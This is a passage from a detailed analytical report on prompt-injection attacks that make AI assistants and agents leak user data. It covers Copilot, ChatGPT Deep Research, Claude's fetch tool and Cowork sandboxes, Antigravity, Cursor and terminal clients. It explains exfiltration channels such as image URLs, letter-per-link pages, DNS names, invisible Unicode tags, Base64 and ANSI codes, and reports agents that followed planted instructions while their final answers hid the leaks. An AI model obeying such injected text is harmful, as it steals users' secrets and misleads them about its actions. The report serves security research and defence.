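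SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) affected the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot carried out instructions in the link's search text as if the user had typed them. It searched the mailbox, took the title of an email, such as one with a security code, and wrote an image with the title in its address. The data then left automatically, whereas in the 2024 Copilot case the click came at the end and sent the data. Both are one-click attacks, but the warning signs differ. In SearchLeak, a cautious user could have noticed only an odd-looking link to a trusted site.

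Microsoft tried to block images in Copilot's answers by wrapping the finished output so that the browser would show any HTML as text. But the page displayed the answer piece by piece while the model was still writing, and the browser requested the image as soon as the tag appeared. That request sent the data out before the output was wrapped. Varonis recommends cleaning the output at the moment of display.

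Two other products had similar problems with timing. GitLab Duo displayed its answers word by word, which could let dangerous HTML get past a filter meant to remove it. The assistant in the writing application Notion asked the user to approve an edit containing an image from an unfamiliar site after it had already made the edit. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* shows the browser sending a company's hiring notes, including candidates' salary expectations, before the user could answer. Notion has fixed this.

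Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, as The Next Web reported, and has patched it on its servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* notes no reports of attackers using it. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another, later one-click Copilot flaw, which Microsoft patched on 18 August 2026. That attack sent data out through Copilot's feature for opening web pages, so restricting images would not have helped.

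### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

An assistant's output may also appear outside the chat window. Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that carries out tasks with the user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks before sending an email or posting a Teams message. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, found that the agent could send messages to its own user without asking, and that the user could not change this.

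In PromptArmor's attack, the user had added a "skill", a file of instructions that teaches the agent a task. The attacker had written five of its 81 lines. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent collected download links for the user's files that work for anyone who has them. It then sent the user a Teams message with the links inside image addresses. When the user opened the message, Teams loaded the images, which gave the attacker the links needed to download the files.

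The images leaked the data regardless of who received the message. The exception for messages to oneself is understandable, but it accounts only for the risk that the wrong person will read them. Restricting images in Copilot Cowork's own window would not have helped, because Teams displayed the message. To prevent the leak, Teams and Outlook would have to block outside images in messages written by an agent, or the agent would have to ask before sending such messages and show the image addresses.

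The whole attack worked in all five trials, and the same planted text also worked when PromptArmor selected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, then among the strongest models. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since an attack that works only 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about one time in 20. Even that lower rate would be a serious problem.

PromptArmor presents this as a risk in the design rather than a bug and reports no fix. It suggests that administrators limit what users can access and block file downloads from sensitive sites. Blocking downloads would hamper staff, who could then view those files only in a browser and could not print them or open them in Word or Excel.

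### The Silent Egress experiment

A link preview can also bring an injected instruction into an agent's context. Some agents automatically fetch any link in the user's message and add the page's title, description and text to the context. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a malicious page could use this to make an agent leak a secret. The injected instruction told the agent to send a web request containing a secret key from the context, so the data left through the agent's web-request tool, not through a preview.

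In every run, the user asked for a summary of the page. The researchers put the instruction, which asked for the key either whole or in four pieces, in the page's title, description, body or link text. The page was reached either directly or through redirects. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs, using qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, on their own machine. They counted a leak when a request arrived at the attacker's server, whatever the agent told the user. No such request arrived in 120 runs with harmless pages.

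With malicious pages, requests arrived in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88% (the abstract gives 0.89). They arrived in 238 of the 240 runs where the instruction asked for the whole key at once, and in 185 of the 240 where it asked for the key in pieces, which was harder for the model.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless and the data appeared only in the requests. A safety check that read only the answer would have missed those leaks. This result probably applies well beyond the one small model tested, because an agent can always do something in a tool call and leave it out of its final answer.

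We can learn much less about real products from the success rate, because Lan and colleagues put the secret in plain view, gave the model almost no other instructions and tested no larger models. More capable models could be more vulnerable, as they suggest, because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably. But developers also train models to resist injections, and the gains that Guo and colleagues measured suggest the opposite.

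Lan and colleagues also tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, which succeeded in all 30 runs when no defence was used. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages reduced the success rate to 67%. Marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference by itself, and with both defences the attack still succeeded in 57% of runs. A list of permitted domains stopped every leak.

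That last result was bound to occur if the software enforced the list, because the attacker's server was, by design, clearly outside it. The test could not reproduce an expired domain or a form service on a permitted domain. Another filter also stopped every leak, but it looked for suspicious words such as "collect" in the address, and the researchers had used "collect" in the attack's addresses. The comparison supports checking requests in software over asking the model to be careful, but it overstates how well a list would work against an attacker who knows what is on it.

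The figures for splitting the key are also doubtful. The paper reports that 26% of runs had sensitive data in the first request, and 16% had it in the first three requests. By the paper's own definition, the second figure includes every run counted in the first, so it cannot be lower. It is still plausible that small pieces are harder to spot, since a filter that looks for a complete key would miss them.

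### Reports that vendors declined

Some companies do not accept that these leaks are vulnerabilities. When Rehberger reported several problems in the chatbot Grok, including data leaks, its maker xAI asked questions for weeks and then closed all the reports as "Informational". A researcher who reported a leak through images in Google's coding application Antigravity in November 2025 said that Google called it intended behaviour. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes another leak, through Antigravity's browser, and reports that Google's approach was to include a disclaimer. However, Willison noted that Google's page for bug hunters listed data leaks as a known issue that it was working to fix, and new reports of known issues earned no reward.

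In October 2025 the security company Checkmarx reported that Copilot Chat, after reading an attacker-controlled article, could write an image that leaked a key from a developer's machine. Microsoft replied that the attack needed several non-default actions, did not work reliably and came with warnings (Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* includes the full reply). Microsoft also assumes that people in such an environment review and trust the code they choose to run. It closed the report in November without a fix, but passed the matter on to its engineers.

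The first of these reasons fairly supports a lower severity rating, since EchoLeak needed no unusual settings. Unreliability is a weaker reason, because an attacker can plant the same text in many places. The point about trusted code does not really apply to an article that an assistant reads for background, because the developer does not run the article and may not see it.

A service that handles a company's bug reports may reject one before the company sees it. PromptArmor sent its Notion report through HackerOne, which receives bug reports for other companies, and HackerOne closed it as "Not Applicable" on 29 December 2025. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January. Notion then contacted PromptArmor, explained that the report had never reached its own team, and had a fix running that night.

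Google's position on clickable links in Gemini is easier to defend. Gemini does not display outside images, but Checkmarx showed that a link could still carry data out if the user clicked it. Google closed the report after four days, calling the problem infeasible to fix and not severe enough to track as a security bug. Gemini removes links that Google already knows to be malicious, but this does not help against a domain an attacker has just registered. Removing every outside link would stop the leak, but an assistant that searches the web could then not link to its sources. Gemini could show the full address before opening a link, which would let a careful user spot a plain-text password but not an encoded one.

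## Rules on which web addresses an assistant may open

A client can check the whole address instead of just the site. If an assistant may open only exact addresses that existed before the conversation began, those addresses cannot contain a login code that the user received this morning. Who owns the site then matters much less, because the owner learns nothing from the request that was not already in the address.

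The rule also handles redirects, which send a browser from one site to another. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) cites redirects as one reason lists of trusted sites are not enough, since a check that looks only at the first site can approve a request that ends up at the attacker's. An address that existed before the conversation can't contain a secret from it, so a redirect can't pass one on.

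The hard part is establishing that an address really is older. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to revise their answers.

### OpenAI's early checks

In December 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a check called url_safe. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT web page sent the image's address to OpenAI's server, which classified it as safe or unsafe. OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a quick test with 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, including the one for "a", while the one for "d" failed for no apparent reason. Rehberger could still send the word "hi" to an outside server, one letter per image. The iPhone app did not have the check. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the fix "half-baked", since OpenAI could simply have blocked outside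 images.

The security company Imperva later worked out more of the logic. According to Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, url_safe essentially approved an address if the same text appeared anywhere on the user's side of the conversation. This stopped the model from adding a password to the end of an address. But an attacker's text can also be on the user's side, for example because the user pasted it, and it can include a whole set of addresses. The check also accepted the beginning of any address it found, so one long address could serve as many short ones. Bare domain names passed as well, and an attacker could buy one for each character at a dollar or two each.

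ChatGPT's browsing tool had a similar rule and a similar weakness. In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, Schwartzman (2024) hid an instruction in a long piece of code for the user to paste. The instruction included one address for each age range, and ChatGPT was to open the one that matched the user. None of the addresses contained the user's age, but the attacker could see from the server which one ChatGPT had opened. ChatGPT could guess the age without being told it, for example from a remark about retiring in five years. A more elaborate version sent a postal code digit by digit. Schwartzman reported this to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a service that receives bug reports for companies, and was told it was not applicable.

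The security company Tenable found that url_safe also trusted some sites outright. Links from Microsoft's search engine Bing always passed, and Bing's search results are Bing links that redirect to the listed site. Nobody can alter these links to add data, so Tenable's researchers got Bing to index one page for each letter, then had ChatGPT spell out private information with the resulting links (*HackedGPT*, 2025). Tenable reported the problem in December 2024, and its *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) listed no solution. By November 2025 OpenAI had fixed some of the seven problems in Tenable's wider report, though several of the demonstrations still worked with GPT-5.

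### The public index

In January 2026 OpenAI described a stricter test. The company runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT automatically opens a page or loads an image, the software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, ChatGPT proceeds. Otherwise the software either prompts the model to try another site or warns the user and waits for a decision.

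Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that, as far as Rehberger knows, ChatGPT also accepts any address that the user has entered in the same chat. To get any other address accepted, an attacker now has to publish the page and wait for OpenAI's crawler to find it, rather than just mention the address.

OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url. According to *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Safe Url also covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that compiles reports. OpenAI writes that most of the attacks it knows of fail before reaching this check because the model refuses to send the data, but it gives no figures.

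### Anthropic's fetch tool

Claude opens web pages with web fetch, a tool Anthropic released to developers in September 2025. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* states that "Claude is not allowed to dynamically construct URLs" (web addresses). Claude can open only addresses that the user provided or that appeared in earlier search or fetch results. Software outside the model enforces this, so the request fails even if an injected instruction leads Claude to add the user's data to an address.

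Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, liked the ban on composed addresses but noticed a problem with the exceptions. Developers often paste outside material, such as an email, into the message their application sends on the user's behalf. The tool then treats any address in that material as if the user had provided it. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and advises developers who worry about leaks to turn the tool off, limit the number of requests or restrict it to known safe domains.

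The rule also did not fully match the idea behind it. An address in an earlier fetch result may have been created during the conversation, since a website can generate new links when someone visits it.

### How much a choice of address reveals

Even if every permitted address is old and harmless, an attacker can learn something from which one the assistant opens. A choice among N addresses carries at most log₂(N) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request can carry up to about 5.17 bits.

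Ten such requests can carry up to 51.7 bits if the attacker sees them in order. They may carry less if the client refuses to open the same address twice, if a browser reuses its stored copy instead of sending a second request, or if requests for several images arrive out of order. The table gives the maximum for exactly ten requests.

| Can an address repeat? | Does the attacker see the order? | Number of possible messages | Bits |
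|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 36¹⁰, about 3.7 quadrillion | 51.7 |
| No | Yes | 36 × 35 × … × 27, about 920 trillion | 49.7 |
| Yes | No | about 3.2 billion | 31.6 |
| No | No | about 254 million | 27.9 |

A ban on repeats removes only two bits, although it makes it harder for an attacker to spell words with double letters. Hiding the order from the attacker removes 20 bits or more. With both restrictions, 254 million messages are still possible, far more than the million possible six-digit login codes, which need just under 20 bits. A random password of eight lowercase letters and digits needs 41.4 bits, so it would fit only if the attacker could see the order. A random 40-character key would not fit in any of the four cases.

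These are upper limits, and a model may fall well short of them. To send a code as an unordered set of pages, a model would first have to convert the code by calculation. Schwartzman's postal-code attack used a much simpler scheme, and ChatGPT still opened the wrong addresses until the planted text included a short program to calculate them.

Limiting the number of requests reduces a leak more than limiting the number of addresses, because halving the requests halves the total data leaked, while halving the list of addresses removes only one bit from each request. Rehberger suggests that an attacker could use thousands of pages instead of 36. With 4,096 pages, each request could carry 12 bits, and two requests would be enough for a login code. In 2024 Schwartzman found that ChatGPT would open at most ten addresses per user message and none of them twice. This kind of limit resets with each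 message, so it slows an attack that spans a whole conversation but doesn't stop it.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

OpenAI's products went through this sequence in 2025, starting with an attack that put the data straight into the web address. *ShadowLeak*, a report by the security company Radware, describes a user who asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails about a new employee. One email is from the attacker and looks like a note about a company restructuring. It tells the assistant to look up the employee on a "compliance" site, which belongs to the attacker, by adding the employee's name and home address to a web address.

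Deep Research opened the address with its own browsing tool, on OpenAI's servers. The user saw no image or link, and an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen the request. Radware found no restriction on this tool comparable to url_safe, which OpenAI had been applying to images for a year and a half.

The model refused Radware's first, blunt requests. When it did consider the attacker's address, it flagged the address as suspicious and searched the web for it instead of opening it. The email that finally worked told the model to keep trying and to encode the personal details first, supposedly for security. Radware reports a success rate of 100% in repeated tests. OpenAI later published what appears to be the same email and put its success rate at 50%. Radware had several versions of the email, so both figures could be right.

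Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. After the fix, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, even when told to add something to them.

ZombieAgent got around the fix by supplying the addresses ready-made:

1. The attacker sends an email with a list of addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space.
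2. The user asks ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account.
3. ChatGPT reads the email, finds the private information that it asks for, and opens the matching addresses one character at a time.
4. The attacker reads the information from the server's log.

Radware also dealt with lost order and repeated letters by numbering the addresses by position, so that "a" as the first character had a different address from "a" as the second. Ten characters take 360 addresses this way instead of 36. No address needs to occur twice and the order of arrival no longer matters, so the attacker recovers all 51.7 bits.

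Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware does not say what OpenAI changed. The public index that OpenAI described six weeks later would block the attack if the crawler had never seen the attacker's pages. But Rehberger points out on Embrace The Red that anyone with a fairly large website probably has 36 indexed pages already, and OpenAI's own technical paper acknowledges this workaround. He still considers the index a significant improvement. With it, an attacker who could once send a whole email in one request needs a separate request for every few bits.

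### Links made up during the conversation

The gap in Anthropic's rule led to a leak in 2026. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes Ayush Paul's attack on the ordinary Claude chat application, which can remember things about the user from past conversations. On his website, Paul told Claude that it had to identify its user before it could read the page. He provided a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to reach the user's profile by following the links letter by letter. Claude gave away the user's name, home city and employer by doing so. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing odd.

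A choice among 26 links carries at most 4.7 bits, slightly less than in ZombieAgent. But the attacker did not have to prepare a list of links, because the site could generate new ones after every request. Banning repeated addresses would not have helped, since each address could be new. Shuffling the order of requests would not have helped either, because Claude had to open a link from one set before it could see the next.

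Anthropic paid no reward, saying it had already found the problem itself. It fixed it by July 2026, and the fetch tool no longer follows links in pages it has fetched. The rule is now closer to the original idea. Claude can still choose among search results, but an attacker has much less control over those.

A public index would also have blocked Paul's version, because an attacker would need more than 300 million indexed pages to offer every possible six-letter name as a chain of links. With Radware's numbering, however, 156 pages could cover the same names (one page for each of 26 letters in each of six positions), so an index would only have forced the attacker to switch methods.

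### Checks that miss some requests

An address rule is useful only if it covers every request. Rehberger still worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the company's index or may not build it into new features. He has good reason to worry, because the iPhone application lacked the 2023 check and Deep Research had no equivalent when Radware tested it.

Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307), a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that became public in January 2026, shows the same problem within one conversation. Copilot applied its safeguard against leaks only to the first request, so an injected instruction to repeat the request leaked the data on the second attempt. According to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, the data left through Copilot's own outgoing requests, not through an image. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

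### Permitted sites where the attacker has an account

Besides reading web pages, some agents run programs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment on a computer. These programs can upload files as well as request addresses. Developers usually restrict a sandbox to an allow-list, a list of permitted destinations. An attacker who can open an account at one of those destinations could still receive uploaded files there.

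The default allow-list for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks (unrelated to Microsoft's Copilot Cowork), included the address of Anthropic's API. Other programs use Claude through this API, and customers can also store files there. Willison reported in January 2026 that PromptArmor had planted an instruction containing the attacker's API key, a kind of password for an Anthropic account. The agent used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account, where the attacker could collect them. Willison did not mention a fix.

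Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described this route in October 2025, with an attack that saved the user's latest chat to a file in Claude's sandbox and uploaded it. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day*, a 2026 report on the Claude chat application, describes it again. The victim followed a link that opened Claude with an ordinary-looking question already typed in. The link also added invisible instructions, which took effect when the victim pressed Enter. Expert Insights' *Claude AI Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal Chat Data Through Hidden Prompts* explains that the sandbox blocked the usual outbound connections but allowed access to Anthropic's API, so Claude could upload past conversations to the attacker's account. Anthropic had fixed the hidden-instruction flaw by the time Oasis published and was still working on the remaining issues.

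More surprisingly, the default list for the browser tool in Google's Antigravity included Webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and watch the requests that arrive. In the PromptArmor attack mentioned earlier, a web page posing as a programming guide got Antigravity to collect the user's keys for Amazon's cloud service and add them to a Webhook.site address. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to the file containing the keys, so the model ran a command to print it instead. Google had listed this kind of leak as a known issue.

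A rule about exact addresses would have helped in only one of these products, Antigravity, where the address contained the user's keys and so could not have existed before. The address for uploading files to Anthropic is public and the same for every customer. The stolen data is in the body of the request, and the API key determines which account receives it. To close this route without cutting off the API, Anthropic would have to refuse requests that use any key but the user's own.

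### What OpenAI guarantees, and the cost of warnings

OpenAI says the safeguard is meant only to prevent an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself when fetching resources". OpenAI does not promise that a page's content is trustworthy or free of misleading or harmful instructions, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, or that browsing is safe in every sense. An indexed page passes the check even if it contains injected instructions.

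In the guarantee, the word "quietly" excludes leaks that the user approves after a warning, and "through the URL itself" excludes leaks through the choice of address. In an attack with 36 indexed pages, every address is public and none contains anything about the user. The guarantee therefore holds as written, even though the attacker learns the login code from which addresses the assistant opens.

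The rule also interferes with ordinary browsing, because many useful addresses are not in any public index. A page may be only an hour old, or a document may have a private link. A train search often puts the stations and date into the address, and quite possibly nobody has made that exact search before. In such cases ChatGPT has to find another source or ask the user.

OpenAI argues that strict lists of trusted sites lead to frequent warnings and teach people to click through them without thinking. The same could happen with its own index if ordinary requests often fail the check, but OpenAI has not published how often they do. When a link fails, OpenAI shows the user the address and warns that the link is not verified and may share data from the conversation. If the user has just asked about trains on Friday, the warning is accurate but the sharing is harmless, since the address has to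 contain the date. After a dozen such warnings, the same person may well approve an address that contains a login code, particularly if the code is encoded. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that ChatGPT shows users the information it is about to send, which should help when that information is readable.

Anthropic's fetch tool refuses an address that breaks its rule, rather than showing a warning that users could get used to. This makes the assistant less capable. Since the July 2026 repair, Claude can open the contents page of an online manual but cannot follow its links to a chapter unless a search also returns that chapter or the user pastes in the address.

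## Encodings that hide instructions or pack data

An encoding is another way of writing the same content. For example, web addresses write a space as %20. Anyone who knows the rule can decode the text, whereas decrypting encrypted text also requires a secret key. Here is the word "cat" in five encodings.

| Encoding | "cat" becomes | A reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode tags | characters number E0063, E0061 and E0074 | nothing |
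| Zero-width binary | 24 characters without width, one for each binary digit | nothing |
| Base64 | Y2F0 | a meaningless string |
| Hexadecimal | 63 61 74 | numbers |
| ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places | png | different letters |

Attackers may encode text to hide an instruction from people, make it unreadable to a filter, fit stolen data into something like a web address, or produce characters that another program will treat as a command.

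### Characters that screens leave blank

Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number. It includes a block of characters called tags, which has a tag version of each ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark. Adding E0000 to the number of a normal character gives the number of its tag version. The designers meant tags to label the language of a passage for software, so screens don't display them. The standard had deprecated them by version 5.0, as Graves (2026) notes in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, but their numbers are still assigned to them. Most are now used in emoji. The flag of Scotland, for example, is a black flag followed by six tag characters.

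A model receives text as tokens, which a program called a tokenizer produces from the underlying characters rather than from what the screen displays. According to Graves, earlier work found that tokenizers keep tag characters as distinct tokens. The correspondence between tags and ordinary letters is easy to learn because each tag's character code differs from its letter's by the same amount.

Riley Goodside, who had made prompt injection widely known in 2022, found in January 2024 that ChatGPT followed instructions written in tags. OpenAI fixed this, according to Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*. It soon emerged that models could also write tags, which is how the 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot hid stolen messages in a link.

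Tags also survive copying and pasting. When Willison quoted the researcher who had reported the image leak in Google's Antigravity in November 2025, he copied 21 invisible characters onto his blog along with the researcher's Twitter name. They spell "if asked about this u", apparently the start of a longer sentence.

Many other characters are invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. In all three, 130 of them had no visible effect, though some might show up in other programs.

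### Tags in a tool description and a skill

In 2025 Rehberger returned to the harmless message-of-the-day server and used tag text to hide an instruction in its tool description for Claude to call a second tool, "enter_matrix", first. The description looked normal in Claude Desktop, but when the user asked for the message of the day, Claude called "enter_matrix" before the requested tool. The client required permission before each call, so a careful user could have noticed the unexpected tool, though not the reason for it. According to Embrace The Red, some security scanners for MCP servers did not detect such text, which gave their users a false sense of security.

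A year later Rehberger tried the same thing with a skill file, like the one in the Copilot Cowork attack. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes how he took a skill on security best practices from OpenAI's collection and added an invisible instruction to his copy. When a user ran the skill with Claude, the agent opened its answer with "Trust No AI", then downloaded a script from Rehberger's site and ran it.

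Rehberger had turned on automatic approval of commands for the demonstration; otherwise, the user could have refused them. Nobody had tampered with OpenAI's collection, so a real attacker would still have to get people to install the altered copy. But the usual advice to read the file first would not have helped those people.

Rehberger also scanned OpenAI's skills and a public collection for the agent OpenClaw. He found ordinary emoji and a few test files for other scanners, but nothing that looked malicious. The evidence for skills is therefore a working demonstration rather than real attacks.

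An attacker can also hide text in a skill without tags, by putting it in an HTML comment, a note in a page's code that browsers do not display. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes a plain-English instruction hidden this way at the end of an otherwise legitimate skill. The instruction influenced the models tested. When a system prompt forbade sensitive actions, the models stopped making the malicious tool calls and pointed out the suspicious text.

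### Hidden text and unreadable text

Chang and colleagues distinguish presentation visibility, which depends on the view a reviewer has, from instruction interpretability, which depends on whether the reviewer could understand the text once it was in view. The HTML comment and the tags in Rehberger's skill are hidden, but plain English once revealed. A Base64 string in the middle of a web page is visible but unreadable. Zero-width binary would count as both hidden and unreadable, because revealing it gives only a string of ones and zeros.

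Showing a reviewer everything the model receives therefore reveals instructions hidden in the comment and the tags, but not those encoded in Base64. A filter that reads a page's full code can also see a comment, but it may be a much smaller model than the agent it protects and fail to understand an encoding that the agent reads easily. Chang and colleagues add that encoding does not always get text past a filter, since the filter may reject text just because it looks encoded.

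### Base64 and the support ticket

Base64 carries arbitrary data through systems that accept only text, such as email. A computer stores each letter of "cat" as eight binary digits, 24 in all. Base64 cuts them into four groups of six and writes each group as one of 64 characters:

- 011000 is 24, written Y
- 110110 is 54, written 2
- 000101 is 5, written F
- 110100 is 52, written 0.

Three letters become four, so the encoded text is a third longer than the original.

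In August 2025 the security company Zenity Labs showed how an outsider could use Base64 against a software company's developers. Many companies connect their support mailbox to Jira, a program that tracks tasks, so that a customer's email automatically becomes a ticket. The attacker's email contained a Base64 string presented as part of an error report. A developer using the code editor Cursor, connected to Jira through a tool server, asked Cursor's agent to look at the ticket. The agent decoded the string without being told to and, at least some of the time, followed the instruction inside. The instruction was to search the company's code for a login token, send the token to the attacker's site and tell the developer that the ticket was about a timeout.

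An unreadable string in an error report looks normal to a developer, so the attacker didn't need to make it invisible. But the encoding did not ensure that the model would comply. Models often refuse to steal keys, so the attacker also gave the token an innocent name.

Cursor called this a known issue and recommended that users review each tool server and connect only those that access trusted content. Willison, who reported the exchange, mentioned no fix and considered the advice difficult to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text to a model. A Jira server that isn't malicious could still pass on a stranger's email.

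### Whether encoding adds a power of its own

Unlike links and calls to other tools, encodings mostly do not extend what an attacker can do, though Rehberger's warning about tool servers lists all three together. An encoded request to forward an email can achieve nothing that the same request in English could not, provided the model follows both. The encoding changes who can inspect the request on its way to the model, so Damianakis and Psounis count it as part of an injection's construction.

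In the PDF case, Claude refused a destructive command but ran it in encoded form. This case is harder because the encoding seems to have got past the model's own judgement. But that judgement is also a kind of inspection, and encoding the command didn't make it more powerful. The attacker had encoded it twice, with Base64 and ROT13, and presented decoding and running it as a single setup step, so Claude probably committed to the step before it had decoded the command.

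A web address cannot contain spaces or line breaks, so an attacker who wants to put a whole paragraph of stolen data in one has to encode it. Domain names allow little besides letters, digits and hyphens, with at most 63 characters between dots. Encoding converts the data into permitted characters but does not increase how much an address or domain name can hold, and Base64 makes the data a third longer.

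Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had a flaw that could leak data through domain names. Before a computer can contact a site, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The lookup reaches a server that the domain's owner can control, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive data in the part of the name before the first dot, even if no connection to a website follows. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* shows text in a file getting the agent to take secrets from a settings file and put them into such a name, using Base64 to make them fit. Claude Code normally asked for approval before running a command, but the leak was possible because a few commands were pre-approved. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann* (2025), lists four of these that could leak data through DNS. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025.

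Some programs, however, treat certain characters in a model's output as instructions. PromptArmor describes an attack on Claude's add-in for Excel that had Claude write a summary of the user's figures into a formula that loads an image. Claude only writes the formula as text, but Excel runs it and can do things Claude can't do by itself.

### Codes that a terminal obeys

A terminal is the text window where programmers type commands. Text printed there can contain control codes, sequences that begin with an invisible "escape" character and make the window change colour, move the cursor, clear the screen or turn words into a link. These codes predate language models by decades. In late 2024 Leon Derczynski described how models can output the escape character, and Rehberger tested what an injection could do with it.

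Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* reports that injected text could make an assistant's answer flash, beep, wipe the screen and put text on the user's clipboard. The injected text could also create a link containing data from the conversation. VS Code's terminal displayed such links but asked for confirmation before opening one, while Apple's Terminal did not make them clickable. More seriously, one control sequence made Apple's Terminal look up a domain name, as David Leadbeater had shown at a security conference in 2023.

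The spreadsheet attack mentioned earlier used this behaviour. As Chang and colleagues describe it, everything started from one cell:

1. The attacker writes an instruction in the cell, to take effect only if the user asks about a customer called Johann.
2. The user asks a command-line assistant about Johann.
3. The model reads the sheet, collects information from other customers' rows and writes it into a control sequence in its answer.
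4. The assistant prints the answer, and the macOS Terminal looks up a domain name that contains the information.
5. The attacker reads it on the server that answers for the domain.

Limiting the model's tools or requiring approval would have made no difference, because the terminal made the DNS request. It could have made the same kind of request while displaying a hostile log file, with no AI involved. The model added the private data, which a fixed log file could not contain unless its author already knew it. Apple has fixed the behaviour, according to Security Arsenal's *macOS Terminal ANSI Escape Code DNS Exfiltration* (2026), but Macs without the update remain exposed.

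Control codes can also hide instructions from the user. The security company Trail of Bits tested Claude Code with a tool whose result included a sentence in white letters on the terminal's white background. The developer saw an ordinary description of their computers, but Claude also read the hidden sentence and advised downloading software from the attacker's server. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reports that the version tested did not filter these codes from tool descriptions or results, and mentions no fix. White letters are readable on the dark backgrounds many programmers use, but an attacker could instead move the cursor back and print harmless text over the instruction.

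Rehberger's advice to print control characters as visible text works against both problems. A client has to change only the escape character, since all the sequences that modern terminals recognise begin with it. His version prints it as ^[ and leaves the rest of the sequence as harmless text. Answers then lose their colours and links. If a developer let colour codes through and blocked the rest, the white-on-white trick would still work because it needs only colour.

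### How often models follow hidden text

Graves measured how five models respond to invisible instructions. Each of 30 trivia questions carried a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer, written either in tags or in zero-width binary. Depending on the condition, the model received no hint, only the numbers of the hidden characters, or the full decoding rules. In half the conditions it could also run Python programs. The test produced 8,308 answers, including some to questions with no hidden text. The shares that gave only the hidden answer were as follows.

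| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

Python matters because a model that cannot read the characters directly can write a short program to decode them. But these averages are high largely because about three quarters of the runs included a hint. Without a hint, no model followed the hidden text more than 1.1% of the time without a tool or 11% with one. With Python and a hint, Opus followed the text hidden in tags every time.

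The hints were in the system prompt, which someone who plants text in an email cannot edit. Graves therefore takes the high figures to measure what models can decode, and the low ones to measure how readily they act on hidden text unprompted. This makes sense for emails and web pages, but less so for tool servers, because Claude Desktop put their descriptions in the system prompt.

An attacker can also put a visible hint next to the hidden text. In a demonstration against Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, Rehberger preceded the invisible instruction with a short visible phrase that asked the assistant to decode and run what followed. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* reports that this improved reliability, though the attack remained less reliable than ordinary text and newer Claude models sometimes refused. An attacker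 who can adjust the wording until it works will succeed more often than a fixed instruction placed in a trivia question, so the rates measured without hints probably underestimate a determined attacker's success.

One of Graves' comparisons is misleading. Sonnet followed hidden instructions that began with an order to ignore everything earlier 59.6% of the time, against 43.7% for polite ones. Graves suggests that the forceful wording may have made Sonnet more obedient. But the forceful instructions always came with full decoding rules, while the polite average appears to include the runs with no hint, which could account for the difference. Opus followed forceful instructions less often than polite ones (23.9% against 32.0%) despite the extra help, which is better evidence that its training made it wary of such language.

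The hidden instructions were also harmless, so the figures do not measure how often a model would decode and follow a request to steal something. All five models are now about a year old or older. Larger tests provide little evidence about hidden text because most of the nine benchmarks that Chang and colleagues examined consist mainly of visible, plainly worded attacks.

### What removal costs

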